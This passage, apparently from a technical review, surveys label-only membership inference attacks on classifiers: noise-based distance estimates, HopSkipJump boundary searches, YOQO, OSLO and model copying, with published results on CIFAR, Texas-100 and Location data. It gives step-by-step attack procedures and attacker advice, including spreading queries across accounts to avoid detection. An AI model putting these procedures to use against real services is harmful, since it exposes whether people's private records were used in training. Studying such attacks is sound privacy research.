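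Strong noise also moves inputs into regions far from any real example, where the decision boundary may have little to do with the training data. Rahimian and colleagues reported that perturbation beyond the best level made their attack "random and noisy". They queried only 100 noisy copies per example, which may partly explain that effect.

### One noise level for near and far examples

Because the best σ is proportional to the distance, no single σ is best for all examples. Suppose the attacker uses 100 copies and σ = 0.95, the best σ for an example at distance 1.5. For an example at distance 0.3, the estimate then has an error of 0.12, or 40% of the distance. That example's own best σ would give an error of 0.04. For an example at distance 4, the chance that the label flips on any of the 100 copies is about 0.1%, so the attacker cannot distinguish it from an example at distance 5.

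The best σ therefore depends on which examples the attacker needs to distinguish. Balanced accuracy depends mostly on examples near the threshold, which is 2.08 in the class-mean classifier. By the precision formula, the best σ for that distance is about 1.3. To flag only 0.1% of non-members, the attacker needs a threshold near 4.6, where the best σ is about 2.9.

With 100 copies at σ = 1.3, about 6% of non-members tie at the top score, which is 60 times the target false positive rate of 0.1%. At σ = 2.9, the attacker can flag examples with at most three flips. This finds about 1.6% of members and wrongly flags just under 0.1% of non-members. An attacker who knew the exact distances would find 2.6% of members. An attacker who tunes σ for accuracy on a shadow model, as in the fixed-noise procedure, may choose too little noise for a test at a low false positive rate.

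### What adapting the noise to each example would gain

Using the best σ for each example would make the relative error about 1.28/√*N* at every distance, but the best σ depends on the distance the attacker is trying to measure. Yang and Stufken describe the same difficulty in dose-response experiments. Researchers can plan the experiment around a best guess of the unknown values, or run it in stages and use the early results to choose the later doses.

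Perception tests do this one trial at a time. Lisi simulates 100 trials, the first 20 with random stimuli. From then on, the procedure recalculates the estimates after every answer and places the next stimulus at a sweet point or, a quarter of the time, at the estimated threshold. The toolbox *PSYCHOACOUSTICS* implements a related method for hearing tests, in which the experimenter lists several possible response curves in advance. After each answer, the software calculates how likely all the answers so far would be under each curve, and sets the next stimulus at the sweet point of the curve that makes them most likely.

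An attacker could adapt the method as follows:

1. List candidate distances, for example from 0.1 to 10 in equal ratios.
2. Submit a few copies at widely spaced noise levels.
3. For each candidate distance *d*, multiply together the probabilities of the observed labels. A copy at level σ that kept its label contributes Φ(*d*/σ), and a copy that flipped contributes Φ(−*d*/σ).
4. Take the candidate with the largest product and submit the next copy, or the next batch, at 0.63 times that distance.
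5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out, and use the final distance as the membership score.

A rough first guess at the noise level is good enough, because using twice the best level only doubles the number of noisy copies needed. If only a few copies are left for the first stage, the attacker should start with too much noise rather than too little.

Searching for the σ that gives a set flip rate, as described earlier, also adapts σ to each example, and the precision formula can be used to choose that rate. At the 1% rate that Ford and colleagues used, an attacker needs about 57% more copies than at 6% for equal precision. A 10% rate needs only about 8% more copies than 6%, and flips are then frequent enough to count with few copies.

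In the class-mean classifier, adapting σ could add at most one point of accuracy, because one well-chosen noise level and 100 noisy copies already give 71% out of a possible 72%. Adapting σ helps more when the attacker wants to rank examples over a wide range of distances, or has no shadow model on which to tune a fixed level.

Adaptive noise also has drawbacks. Examples far from the decision boundary need stronger noise, so the boundary's curvature distorts their distance estimates more. For images, clipping may keep the noise from reaching the best level for the most distant examples.

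## Measured effects of noise level and query count

Experiments support the theory that a moderate noise level works best and that about a hundred noisy copies capture most of the signal. But the theory doesn't match the measured effect of too much noise, at least on one dataset with thousands of features. The most complete measurements come from Rahimian and colleagues, who ran their histogram attack on five datasets at 21 noise levels each.

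### Five datasets and their best noise levels

Rahimian and colleagues started with eight datasets and dropped three, including the handwritten digits, because even an attacker who saw full confidence scores did barely better than guessing on them. They kept CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and three datasets of yes-or-no records. Purchase-100 lists which of 600 products a customer bought, and the classifier sorts customers into 100 shopping styles. Texas-100 describes hospital patients by 6,169 features, such as diagnoses, and the classifier picks one of the 100 most common procedures. Location lists which of 446 places a person visited and has 30 classes.

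They split each dataset into four equal parts: one to train the target model, one to supply non-members, and two to train and test a single shadow model. Each CIFAR target model was trained on 15,000 images, and the Purchase-100, Texas-100 and Location targets on 20,000, 10,000 and about 1,250 records. Training ran for at most 50 passes and could stop early to prevent overfitting. Test accuracy was still modest, ranging from 35% on CIFAR-100 to 69% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on Purchase-100.

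Rahimian and colleagues varied σ from 0 to 0.20 for images. For binary records, they instead flipped each feature with probability *p*, from 0 to 0.10 in steps of 0.005. Using 100 noisy copies of each example, they kept the noise level with the highest AUC on the shadow model.

| Dataset | Features | Best noise level | Typical change to one copy | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | σ = 0.13 | every color value | 7.2 |
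| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | σ = 0.11 | every color value | 6.1 |
| Purchase-100 | 600 | *p* = 0.015 | 9 flipped features | 3.0 |
| Texas-100 | 6,169 | *p* = 0.005 | 31 flipped features | 5.6 |
| Location | 446 | *p* = 0.015 | 7 flipped features | 2.6 |

The last column uses σ times the square root of the number of features for images, and the square root of the number of flips for binary records. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.13 typically shifts each color value by about 33 on the usual 0–255 scale, so the picture looks grainy but recognizable.

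With 100 copies and a flat boundary, the best σ is about 0.63 times the distance the attacker wants to measure. The two CIFAR noise levels therefore imply distances of about 0.21 and 0.17. These are plausible, since the gradient search in the CIFAR-10 example of Ford and colleagues found a "frog" error at 0.159. That example used one image and a different network, so it confirms only the order of magnitude. The noise vectors are more than 30 times as long as these distances.

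Random flips with probability $p$ spread a linear classifier's scores as much as Gaussian noise with $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. On this scale, the best noise level is about 0.12 for Purchase-100 and Location and 0.07 for Texas-100, close to the best levels for images. The true best level for Texas-100 may be lower, because 0.07 corresponds to $p=0.005$, the lowest nonzero probability on the grid.

The theory also implies that the best noise level is a poor indicator of how much a model leaks, and the results are consistent with this. Purchase-100 and Location have the same best level, but the attack reached an AUC of 0.67 on one and 0.89 on the other. The best σ for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differs by only 0.02, but the attack was much stronger on CIFAR-100.

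### Labels compared with full scores

The next table gives the AUC of the histogram attack for three numbers of copies, at the best noise levels above. The last row gives the AUC of an attack that uses all the confidence scores, passing them to a small neural network trained on the shadow model.

| Attacker sees | Location | Purchase-100 | Texas-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
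| Labels of 10 copies | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Labels of 100 copies | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Labels of 1,000 copies | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Full scores | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

With 100 copies, the attack recovers a little over half of the score-based attack's gain over guessing (0.5) on the image datasets, and about 90% to 100% of it on the binary ones. Rahimian and colleagues suggest that Location gave the best result because it has the fewest features, which makes the noise more likely to push a record towards other classes. But the number of features cannot explain the difference between images and binary records, because the attack recovered 93% of the gain on Texas-100, which has twice as many features as a CIFAR image. The image classifiers were convolutional and the others fully connected, so the experiment doesn't separate the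 effect of the data from that of the model.

The baseline is also uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper the same kind of score-based attack has an AUC of 0.60 on Purchase-100, 0.72 on Texas-100 and 0.81 on Location, instead of 0.69, 0.64 and 0.89. Against those values, the histogram attack beats the full scores on Purchase-100 and recovers only about 60% of their gain on Texas-100. The near-complete recovery on binary data is therefore a rough result, although labels alone clearly leak a great deal on all three binary datasets. Rahimian and colleagues give the same figures for the noise attack in their 2020 preprint, and the published version adds a comparison with the gap attack.

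### How many copies are enough

Increasing the number of copies from 10 to 100 raised the AUC on every dataset, by 0.03 to 0.10. Increasing it from 100 to 1,000 added at most 0.02. Rahimian and colleagues call 100 copies "acceptable and safe", partly because the model's owner might notice and block an attacker who submits many near-identical inputs.

The class-mean classifier behaves similarly. With 1,000 training examples, exact distances give an AUC of 0.79, and 100 noisy copies at σ = 1.8 come within about 0.01 of that. Ten copies give an AUC of about 0.72 and roughly three quarters of the gain from 100 copies. That share was 77% on the Location dataset, but only about 30% to 60% on the other four datasets.

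One likely reason is that Rahimian and colleagues chose each noise level with 100 copies and then reused it with 10. An attacker with fewer copies needs stronger noise, because otherwise most examples produce no flips and tie for the highest score. In the class-mean classifier, 10 copies at σ = 1 give an AUC of only 0.68. The experiment probably understates what an attacker could achieve by tuning the noise with 10 copies.

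### The cost of a wrong noise level

Rahimian and colleagues also attacked each target at a noise level they had tuned on another dataset of the same type. The attacks otherwise used the correct shadow-model procedure, so the change in AUC reflects only the noise level.

| Dataset | AUC at its own best level | AUC at the other level | Change in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.13 to 0.11 |
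| CIFAR-100 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.11 to 0.13 |
| Purchase-100 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.015 to 0.005 |
| Texas-100 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.005 to 0.015 |
| Location | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.015 to 0.005 |

The image results barely changed with the noise level. The AUC for CIFAR-10 was even slightly higher at the level not selected for it, which is possible because the level is selected on the shadow model rather than the target. At the datasets' own levels, the AUCs are 0.01 and 0.02 lower here than in the previous table, although the setting should be the same. A difference of 0.01 is within this variation between measurements, so it doesn't show whether σ = 0.11 or σ = 0.13 is better. This fits the theory's prediction of a broad peak, but it is a weak test because the two levels differ by less than 20%.

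The binary datasets are a harder test because the flip probability changes by a factor of three and the equivalent σ by a factor of about 1.7. Too little noise lowered the attack's score by 0.08 on Location but only 0.02 on Purchase-100. Too much noise lowered it by 0.09 on Texas-100, which is more than two thirds of the attack's gain over guessing.

For a flat boundary, the theory instead predicts that too much noise should do less harm than too little. In the class-mean classifier with 100 copies, raising σ from 1.8 to 3 lowers the attack's accuracy by only about one point. Texas-100's data make strong noise more damaging than that. At *p* = 0.015, each copy has about 93 flipped features instead of 31. A typical patient probably has few of the 6,169 possible entries, so most flips would add diagnoses and procedures that the patient never had. The copies would then not resemble any real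 patient, and the model's labels for them may depend little on its training records.

Random flips also pull every copy's score towards a common value, which may contribute. The pull grows in proportion to *p*, while the random spread grows only with the square root of *p*, so tripling *p* strengthens the pull more. The calculation for Gaussian noise and a flat boundary includes neither effect. For binary records with thousands of features, an attacker who is unsure of the best noise level may do better to start with a low one, although one dataset is weak evidence for a general rule.

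Rahimian and colleagues conclude that an attacker can train one shadow model on a similar dataset and reuse the noise level on other datasets. Their image results are compatible with this, but Texas-100 is a clear exception. An attacker who reused the level on a new dataset would not know beforehand whether that dataset was also an exception.

### Comparison with the gap attack

In the published version, Rahimian and colleagues compare their attack's best accuracy with that of the gap attack, which needs one query and the true label.

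| Dataset | Gap attack | Histogram attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76% | 67% |
| Purchase-100 | 60% | 62% |
| Texas-100 | 65% | 57% |
| Location | 69% | 87% |

The gap attack was ahead by 8 or 9 points on CIFAR-100 and Texas-100. Rahimian and colleagues point out that the models for these two datasets had the lowest test accuracy and so overfit the most. They also suspect that the large number of features in Texas-100 makes it hard to create copies that meaningfully cross the boundary. Ignoring the true label probably accounts for part of the shortfall too.

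CIFAR-10 is the more interesting case for accurate models. Training and test accuracy differed by only about 2 points, so the gap attack reached just 51%, but the noise attack reached 56%. Rahimian and colleagues expect noise to beat the gap attack on real-world classifiers with massive training sets too, because they assume that unseen examples will still lie closer to the boundary than training examples. The class-mean classifier only partly supports this expectation. Increasing its training set from 1,000 to 10,000 examples weakens both attacks, though distance still beats the gap attack by 53% to 50.4%.

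### 10,000 queries on tabular data

Choquette-Choo and colleagues ran their fixed-noise attack, which uses the true label, with 10,000 queries per example on Texas-100, Purchase-100, Location and Adult (US census records). The target models were small, fully connected networks trained on 1,600 records for Location and 10,000 for each of the others.

| Dataset | Gap attack | Noise attack | Attack with all scores |
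|---|---|---|---|
| Texas-100 | 73.9% | 80.3% | 84.0% |
| Purchase-100 | 67.1% | 87.4% | 86.1% |
| Location | 72.1% | 89.2% | 92.6% |
| Adult | 58.7% | 58.7% | 59.9% |

On the first three datasets, the noise attack was 6, 20 and 17 points more accurate than the gap attack. It came within 4 points of the score-based attack on Texas-100 and Location and was slightly more accurate on Purchase-100. Labels can't contain more information than the scores that determine them, so the Purchase-100 result means this score-based attack did not make the best use of the scores.

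On Adult, noise added nothing. The scores gave only 1.2 points more than the gap attack, so there was little for noise to recover. In the class-mean classifier, members' extra distance depends on the number of features per training example. The small gain on Adult may therefore be because it has only 14 attributes per person for 10,000 training records. That ratio doesn't explain everything, since Texas-100 has ten times as many features per record as Purchase-100, but noise helped much less there.

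The two groups' results for Location are close, at 87% and 89.2%, although one attack used 100 copies and the other 10,000. Their results for Texas-100 are far apart, at 57% and 80.3%, although both targets had 10,000 training records. The number of copies is probably not the main reason, because Rahimian and colleagues saw no improvement on Texas-100 between 100 and 1,000 copies. The targets overfitted to different degrees, as the gap attack's accuracy shows (65% against 73.9%). The check on the unaltered example also matters, because it makes the attack of Choquette-Choo and colleagues identical to the gap attack at a threshold of zero, so good tuning should rarely leave it below that baseline.

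Choquette-Choo and colleagues put the price of queries to a commercial service at about $0.10 per thousand, so 10,000 queries would cost around a dollar per person. On a CIFAR-10 model with 2,500 training images, the noise attack was the most accurate of their label-only attacks below about 300 queries, but a search for the nearest boundary point was more accurate with more queries.

Rahimian and colleagues tuned the noise for AUC, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues tuned it for accuracy. Both metrics measure average success, so neither set of results tests the prediction that a very low false positive rate requires stronger noise.

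### Rotations and shifts of different sizes

Choquette-Choo and colleagues found the same rise and fall with non-random alterations. On the same kind of CIFAR-10 model, they submitted each image together with copies rotated by *r* degrees in either direction, which takes three queries. In a separate attack, they submitted each image with copies shifted so that the horizontal and vertical movements added up to *d* pixels, which takes 4*d* + 1 queries. A small neural network trained on the shadow model's results then predicted membership from which copies the target misclassified.

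Attacks using rotations of 1 to 8 degrees or shifts of 1 or 2 pixels beat the gap attack, by 3 to 4 percentage points at the best size. Choquette-Choo and colleagues explain that alterations that are too small or too large affect members and non-members alike, and the same explanation applies to noise.

Rotations are useful over an eightfold range of angles, which resembles the broad peak the theory predicts for σ. But the theory doesn't predict the best angle, because a rotation moves an image along one curved path instead of in a random direction. Repeating the same rotation adds no information, so any more has to come from other angles or other kinds of alteration.

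For models trained on shifted images, the attack was strongest when the attacker's *d* matched the shift used in training. The best *d* therefore reflects the training procedure more than the distance to the boundary. Choquette-Choo and colleagues think an attacker could realistically guess this shift because it usually varies little between models for images of a given type and size.

### Recent noise experiments on other models

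No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have systematically varied the input noise σ in a label-only attack on modern classifiers. *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2025) instead applies the fixed-noise score to classifiers of graphs, such as molecules, and uses altered graphs in place of noisy copies. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests recent models, but varies the noise that the owner adds to the outputs as a defense. The published sweeps of σ on classifiers thus come from networks much less accurate than current ones.

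Some attacks vary the input noise on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. These models have no classes, so the attacks do not measure distance to a decision boundary. *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection* (Li, Chen and Fan, 2025) adds noise to a candidate image once and has the model predict that noise over several denoising steps. The membership score is higher when the predictions agree more closely. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.944 at a noise level of 0.05, peaked at 0.957 at 0.10, and fell to 0.806 at 1.00, the strength normally used in these models. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack found 30.1% of members at a noise level of 0.10, a peak of 31.2% at 0.15, and 4.1% at 1.00. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to strong noise destroying the content of the image. *DIME* (2026), which also examines the query budget, finds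 50.8% of members at the same false positive rate on CIFAR-10, compared with 16.1% for the strongest earlier attack with the same query budget.

Attacks on language models also use noise without measuring distance to the boundary. Galli, Melis and Cucinotta (2024), in *Noisy Neighbors*, add Gaussian noise to the word embeddings and compare the model's perplexity on the original and noisy versions. The AUC has a single clear peak as σ varies. With 10 noisy versions per text, it reached 0.727, compared with 0.753 for an attack that needs shadow models. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization and Robustness-Informed Membership Inference Attacks for LLMs*, measure how much the model's weights would change if it trained on the text, which requires access to the weights. On a model with 6 billion parameters and texts from the forum Hacker News, noise raised accuracy from 79.4% to 97.9%.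 Accuracy leveled off at about 10 noisy versions, but each additional version also had stronger noise, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of versions from that of the noise level. The test sets contained only about 10 to 100 texts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

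## Random noise compared with searches for the nearest boundary point

An attacker can estimate an example's distance to the decision boundary by counting label changes under random noise or by searching for the nearest boundary point. In the most direct comparison, noise was the better membership test up to about 300 queries per example, and the search was better beyond that. Attackers who can train their own models on data like the target's can outperform both methods using only one query.

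### How HopSkipJump finds a nearby boundary point

In *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), Chen, Jordan and Wainwright describe the search that most distance-based label-only attacks use. They wanted to fool image classifiers with changes too small to notice, so the search looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The length of that change is also an estimate of the boundary distance. For an example *x*, the search works as follows:

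1. Blend *x* with uniform random noise, and raise the share of noise until the model returns a wrong label.
2. Submit the midpoint between *x* and the wrongly labeled point. Keep the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeat until the remaining piece is tiny. Its wrongly labeled end lies almost exactly on the boundary.
3. Add many very short random vectors to this boundary point and submit the results. Average the vectors, counting those that lead to a wrong label as positive and the others as negative. The average points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the wrongly labeled region.
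4. Take a step in that direction. In round *t*, the step is as long as the current distance to *x* divided by √*t*. If it leads back to the correct label, halve it until it doesn't.
5. Go back to step 2. When the budget runs out, bisect once more and use the distance between *x* and the last boundary point as the score.

Step 3 works because the parts of the random vectors that run along the boundary do not affect the label, so they cancel in the average. The parts that point across the boundary always count in the same direction, so they add up.

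For the earlier point (4, 2), which lies 2 from the line $3x_1+4x_2=10$, suppose the search starts at (0, 0). The first bisection ends at (2, 1), which is 2.24 from (4, 2). If step 3 finds the right direction, one step and another bisection lead to about (2.42, 0.68), which is 2.05 away. After one more round the distance is 2.02.

The estimated direction is much less accurate in high dimensions. By the formula Li, Xu and colleagues give in *QEBA* (2020), 100 random vectors in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image produce a direction about 82 degrees from the true one, so most of each step is perpendicular to the true direction. QEBA is a variant of HopSkipJump that draws the vectors from a smaller set of directions, such as smooth changes to an image, which are more likely to affect the label.

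The number of random vectors grows from 100 in the first round to 100√*t* in round *t*. Ten rounds on a CIFAR image use roughly 2,500 queries, including about 18 for each bisection.

Chen and colleagues prove that the search converges to a point where the line from the example meets the boundary at right angles. The proof assumes two classes, a smooth boundary and exact directions in step 3. The nearest boundary point has this property, but other points can have it too, so the search may converge to one further away.

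### The nearest crossing and the average over directions

The noise attack adds random vectors to the example itself and records only how many of them change the label. This count summarizes the boundary in all directions. HopSkipJump adds random vectors to a point on the boundary and also uses their directions, so its result describes one particular boundary crossing.

Both methods estimate the same distance when there is a single flat boundary, but their estimates can otherwise differ greatly. With nine perpendicular boundaries, each 0.23 from the example, the flip rate at σ = 0.1 gave an estimate of 0.14, while a successful search would return 0.23. Conversely, a search may find a small, very close region of another class that random noise rarely reaches.

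With random noise, a larger query budget reduces the random error but not the error from curvature. A search can only overestimate the distance, and more queries usually reduce the excess. Chen and colleagues ran a search on 1,000 test images that a CIFAR-10 network classified correctly. The median distance was 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. An attacker who stops at 1,000 queries therefore typically gets an estimate about four times as large as at 20,000, which is harmless only if the excess is similar for members and non-members.

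The search needs more queries on large images. On ImageNet, with about 150,000 features per image, the median distance it found fell from 9.75 after 1,000 queries to 0.84 after 20,000, and the search had still not converged after 25,000. The precision of a noise estimate at a flat boundary does not depend on the number of features, which should favor noise on large inputs. However, the error from curvature may grow with the number of features, and the comparisons of the two methods as membership attacks used small images.

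### Accuracy at different query budgets

Choquette-Choo and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model trained on 2,500 images and found that random noise gave a more accurate attack than the boundary search below about 300 queries per example. With about 2,500 queries, the search was as accurate as a white-box reference that used the model's gradients to find the closest misclassified input, and it matched the best attack that used confidence scores.

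Estimating the distance for shifted copies of an image as well as for the image itself made the attack more accurate still, but took about 12,500 queries. On the CIFAR-100 model trained on 30,000 images, the results were:

| Attack on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gap attack | 83.5% |
| Shifted or rotated copies | 84.6% |
| Search for the nearest boundary point | 88.0% |
| All confidence scores | 88.1% |
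| Search on the image and its shifted copies | 89.2% |

The search was only 4.5 points more accurate than a single query. The model was so overfitted that the search could improve little on the gap attack.

Li and Zhang measured how HopSkipJump improves with more queries on their most overfitted networks. After 131 queries, little more than one round, the AUC was 0.8228 on CIFAR-10 and 0.9266 on CIFAR-100. The AUC stopped changing noticeably after about 2,500 queries, which agrees with the other group's result. They conclude that limiting queries would not be a suitable defense. But the gap attack, which uses one query, has an AUC of 0.815 on the same CIFAR-10 network, so HopSkipJump's first 131 queries improved on it by less than 0.01.

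Stopping a search early can also rank examples in the wrong order by distance. *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* reports the distances a search found for four CIFAR-10 images at different query budgets. After 500 queries, one member appeared closer to the boundary than one non-member, with normalized distances of 0.426 for the member and 0.570 for the non-member. After 1,000 queries the order had reversed, with 0.490 for the member and 0.109 for the non-member. This is an illustration from only four images, but it fits the finding that noise does better at small budgets. The same paper avoids the search by measuring the distance in one fixed direction, which takes 10 to 50 queries.

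### Searches that end at the wrong class

Even with many queries, a search can return different distances for the same example. In *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023), Xu and Tan ran HopSkipJump ten times on each of 200 correctly classified images. They called the distance unstable if the standard deviation across the ten runs was at least a tenth of the mean, which was the case for 64 of the 200 images on CIFAR-10 and 118 on CIFAR-100.

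The estimated distance varied between runs mostly because of the random starting point. An image labeled "cat" may border on both "dog" and "frog", and a search that starts in the frog region tends to follow the frog boundary even if the dog boundary is closer. When all ten runs on a CIFAR-10 image ended in the same class, the distance was stable for 92 of 93 images. When they ended in different classes, it was unstable for 63 of 107.

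Xu and Tan write in their abstract that the ordinary search misses the best distance for more than half of samples. Their count is slightly lower, with the search ending more than 10% further away than the best of three search methods in 93 of 200 cases. The true nearest point may be closer than any of the three found, so the real share could be higher.

Their remedy starts one search in every other class:

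1. Take one correctly classified image from each class other than the example's own.
2. Run HopSkipJump from each of these images for a few rounds.
3. Sort the searches by the distance they have reached and drop the slowest ones.
4. Continue with the rest, and repeat step 3 until only one search is left.

This method missed the best distance for only 1 of the 200 images. Running every search to the end missed none, but with 100 classes it takes 99 times as many queries as a single search. Dropping searches early takes far fewer queries because the order of the classes rarely changes after the first rounds.

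More accurate distance estimates barely improved the attack. On correctly classified images, the AUC rose from 0.629 to 0.638 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.672 to 0.681 on CIFAR-100. The share of members found at a 1% false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 1.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.0% to 1.4% on CIFAR-100. Measurement error was therefore not the main limit on these attacks. Many non-members lie as far from the boundary as members do.

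Random noise has no starting class, so it avoids this problem, but its distance estimates are not necessarily more stable. At the best noise level for a flat boundary, 100 noisy copies give a typical error of 13% of the distance, which would fail Xu and Tan's standard for every image. About 165 copies would pass.

### YOQO: one query chosen with shadow models

An attacker can also infer membership without measuring distance. In *You Only Query Once* (2024), Wu, Qiu and colleagues look for an input near the candidate whose label depends on whether the candidate was in the training set. Adding an example to the training set pushes the nearby boundary away from that example, so the inputs between the old and new boundaries change label. Wu and colleagues call this region the improvement area. A single query on any input in it would reveal membership.

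The region is small, and the attacker cannot see it in the target. The attack, YOQO, uses shadow models to find it:

1. Train 16 shadow models on data that doesn't include the candidate.
2. Train 16 more on the same datasets with the candidate added.
3. For each model trained without the candidate, find the class it considers most likely for the candidate after the true one.
4. Starting from these models' gradients, construct an altered input that the models trained without the candidate assign to that other class, and that the models trained with it assign to the true class.
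5. Submit the altered input to the target. If the target returns the true label, call the candidate a member.

Step 2 has to be repeated for each new candidate. A version that needs less computation skips it and instead penalizes altered inputs that are far from the candidate. This version assumes that a model trained on the candidate will also label nearby inputs correctly.

The next table gives the accuracy of both versions, the gap attack, and a boundary search that used more than 20,000 queries per example.

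| Target's data | Training examples | Gap attack | Boundary search | YOQO | YOQO without step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 67.9% | 81.4% | 81.7% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9,000 | 79.8% | 87.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Traffic signs | 1,000 | 54.1% | 59.9% | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| Purchase-100 | 6,000 | 63.9% | 74.2% | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| Location | 1,000 | 70.9% | 82.3% | 77.5% | 83.3% |

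Wu and colleagues tested each attack on 500 candidates at a time, usually averaging five runs, so differences of a point or two mean little. One query did about as well as the search on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, clearly better on the traffic signs, and clearly worse on Purchase-100. Wu and colleagues suggest that a precise query is harder to construct for records with fewer features.

Another test used the 10% of examples farthest from the decision boundary, half of them members. The distance attack was only 54.1% accurate on these, while YOQO reached 61.2%. For examples this far from the boundary, exact distance is evidently a weak signal of membership.

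YOQO returns only a yes or no, so the attacker cannot raise a threshold to reduce false alarms. In step 4, giving more weight to the models trained without the candidate increases precision (the share of flagged examples that are members) and reduces recall (the TPR, or the share of members that the attack finds). Wu and colleagues nevertheless considered the TPR at a low FPR inapplicable to their attack and did not report it.

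### OSLO: a perturbation fitted to each example

OSLO, the attack by Peng and colleagues, also uses one query, but lets the attacker control false alarms. It works because a change that fools one model often fools another trained on similar data.

1. Train shadow models with several different architectures on auxiliary data that excludes the candidate. Use some of them as source models and the others as validation models.
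2. Change the candidate step by step in the direction that most increases the source models' error on its true label.
3. After each step, check the confidence that a validation model has in the true label. Stop when it falls below a threshold τ.
4. Submit the altered candidate to the target. If the target still returns the true label, call the candidate a member.

The change is just large enough to make a model that wasn't trained on the candidate misclassify it. A target trained on the candidate should still classify it correctly. Lowering τ makes the change larger, so a non-member is less likely to keep its label. This reduces false alarms but also causes the attack to miss more members.

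Peng and colleagues compared the attacks on a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. They tested 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. For each attack they report the highest precision at any setting with recall above 1%. The last column of the table gives these figures recalculated for a population in which one candidate in ten is a member.

| Attack | Queries per example | Highest precision | Precision with one member in ten |
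|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | about 700 | 61.3% | 15% |
| HopSkipJump | about 6,000 | 64.5% | 17% |
| Shifted or rotated copies | about 10 | 69.2% | 20% |
| QEBA | about 6,000 | 71.4% | 22% |
| OSLO | 1 | 96.2% | 74% |

OSLO reached this precision at a recall of 5%, so it correctly flagged about 50 members and wrongly flagged about two non-members. One or two more false alarms would change the precision by several points, but the gap to the other attacks is far larger. On CIFAR-100, OSLO found 6.7% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the best other label-only attack found 0.3%. That false positive rate allows only one false alarm among 1,000 non-members.

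The noise figure probably understates how well noise can work, because this baseline uses the erratic increasing-noise procedure. Peng and colleagues don't report results for a fixed noise level tuned for high precision. But the searches, which take much more computation, did only 3 to 10 points better, so a better noise procedure alone would be unlikely to reach 96%.

Peng and colleagues tested OSLO without the validation models, allowing the same maximum change for every image. The attack found 20.1% of members and wrongly flagged 13% of non-members, a precision of about 61%, the same as for noise. This suggests that OSLO's advantage in precision comes from fitting the size of the change to each example, not from choosing a better direction or using fewer queries. A single distance threshold cannot do this, because some non-members are easy images that lie far from the boundary of any model.

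OSLO queries the target only once, but the attacker must first train shadow models on a large auxiliary dataset. In this experiment the attacker had 25,000 auxiliary images from the same distribution as the target's training data, as many as the target was trained on. The attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture, and OSLO still reached more than 95% precision when the shadow models used a different training algorithm. Peng and colleagues name the auxiliary data as a limitation and suggest that synthetic data could reduce the need for it.

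### Moving the cost elsewhere

An attacker can also avoid queries about individual examples by copying the target first. The attack in *LoMime* (2026) uses the target's labels to build a local copy, then tests membership on the copy without querying the target again. On Purchase, Location and Texas hospital records, building a good enough copy took about as many queries as testing 1% of the training examples on the target would. Membership inference accuracy on the copy was within one point of accuracy on the target.

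According to *XposedMIA*, the strongest versions of that attack use up to a million queries to copy the model. The same number of queries would be enough to test 10,000 candidates with 100 noisy copies each, but only 400 candidates with boundary searches of 2,500 queries each. Copying the model therefore makes sense for an attacker who wants to test many candidates.

Some services return an explanation with each label, such as a slightly altered input that would have received a different label. The distance between the original and altered inputs is an estimate of the boundary distance, so the attacker doesn't need to search for the boundary. *XposedMIA* uses these explanations with one query per example, after setting a threshold on as few as 30 examples whose membership is known, and its success rate reached 0.95. This attack requires more than label-only access, but where explanations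 are available there is little reason to use noise.

### When noise is the sensible choice

Random noise suits an attacker who can submit at most a few hundred queries per example and wants a rough ranking of many candidates. In an experiment by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, label-only attacks were still about 4 percentage points more accurate than the gap attack with fewer than about 100 queries. An attacker with thousands of queries per example should search for the nearest boundary point, starting from several classes if possible. An attacker who has plenty of similar data and wants to be nearly certain about the membership of a few people should use a method like OSLO.

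Peng and colleagues list the Gaussian noise attack as needing no auxiliary data, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues tune its noise level and threshold on a shadow model, so its assumptions are closer to those of OSLO and YOQO than the listing suggests. The practical advantage of noise is that one shadow model can serve for all candidates, and a poorly matched one harms only the choice of noise level and threshold, whereas in OSLO and YOQO the shadow models determine every query.

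Random noise may also work better than a boundary search on records made of zeros and ones. HopSkipJump moves along straight lines between records, so it submits fractional values that no real record contains, while random flips keep every copy valid. Noise with 10,000 copies was 17 points more accurate than the gap attack on Location and 20 points on Purchase-100. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, the search was 11 and 10 points more accurate than the gap attack on the same datasets. The two groups attacked different models, so this is only weak evidence that noise is better.

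Random noise is also easier to use. The attacker can prepare all the noisy copies in advance at a fixed noise level and submit them in any order, from several accounts or over several weeks. In a search, the attacker needs the labels from one round before constructing the next round's queries.

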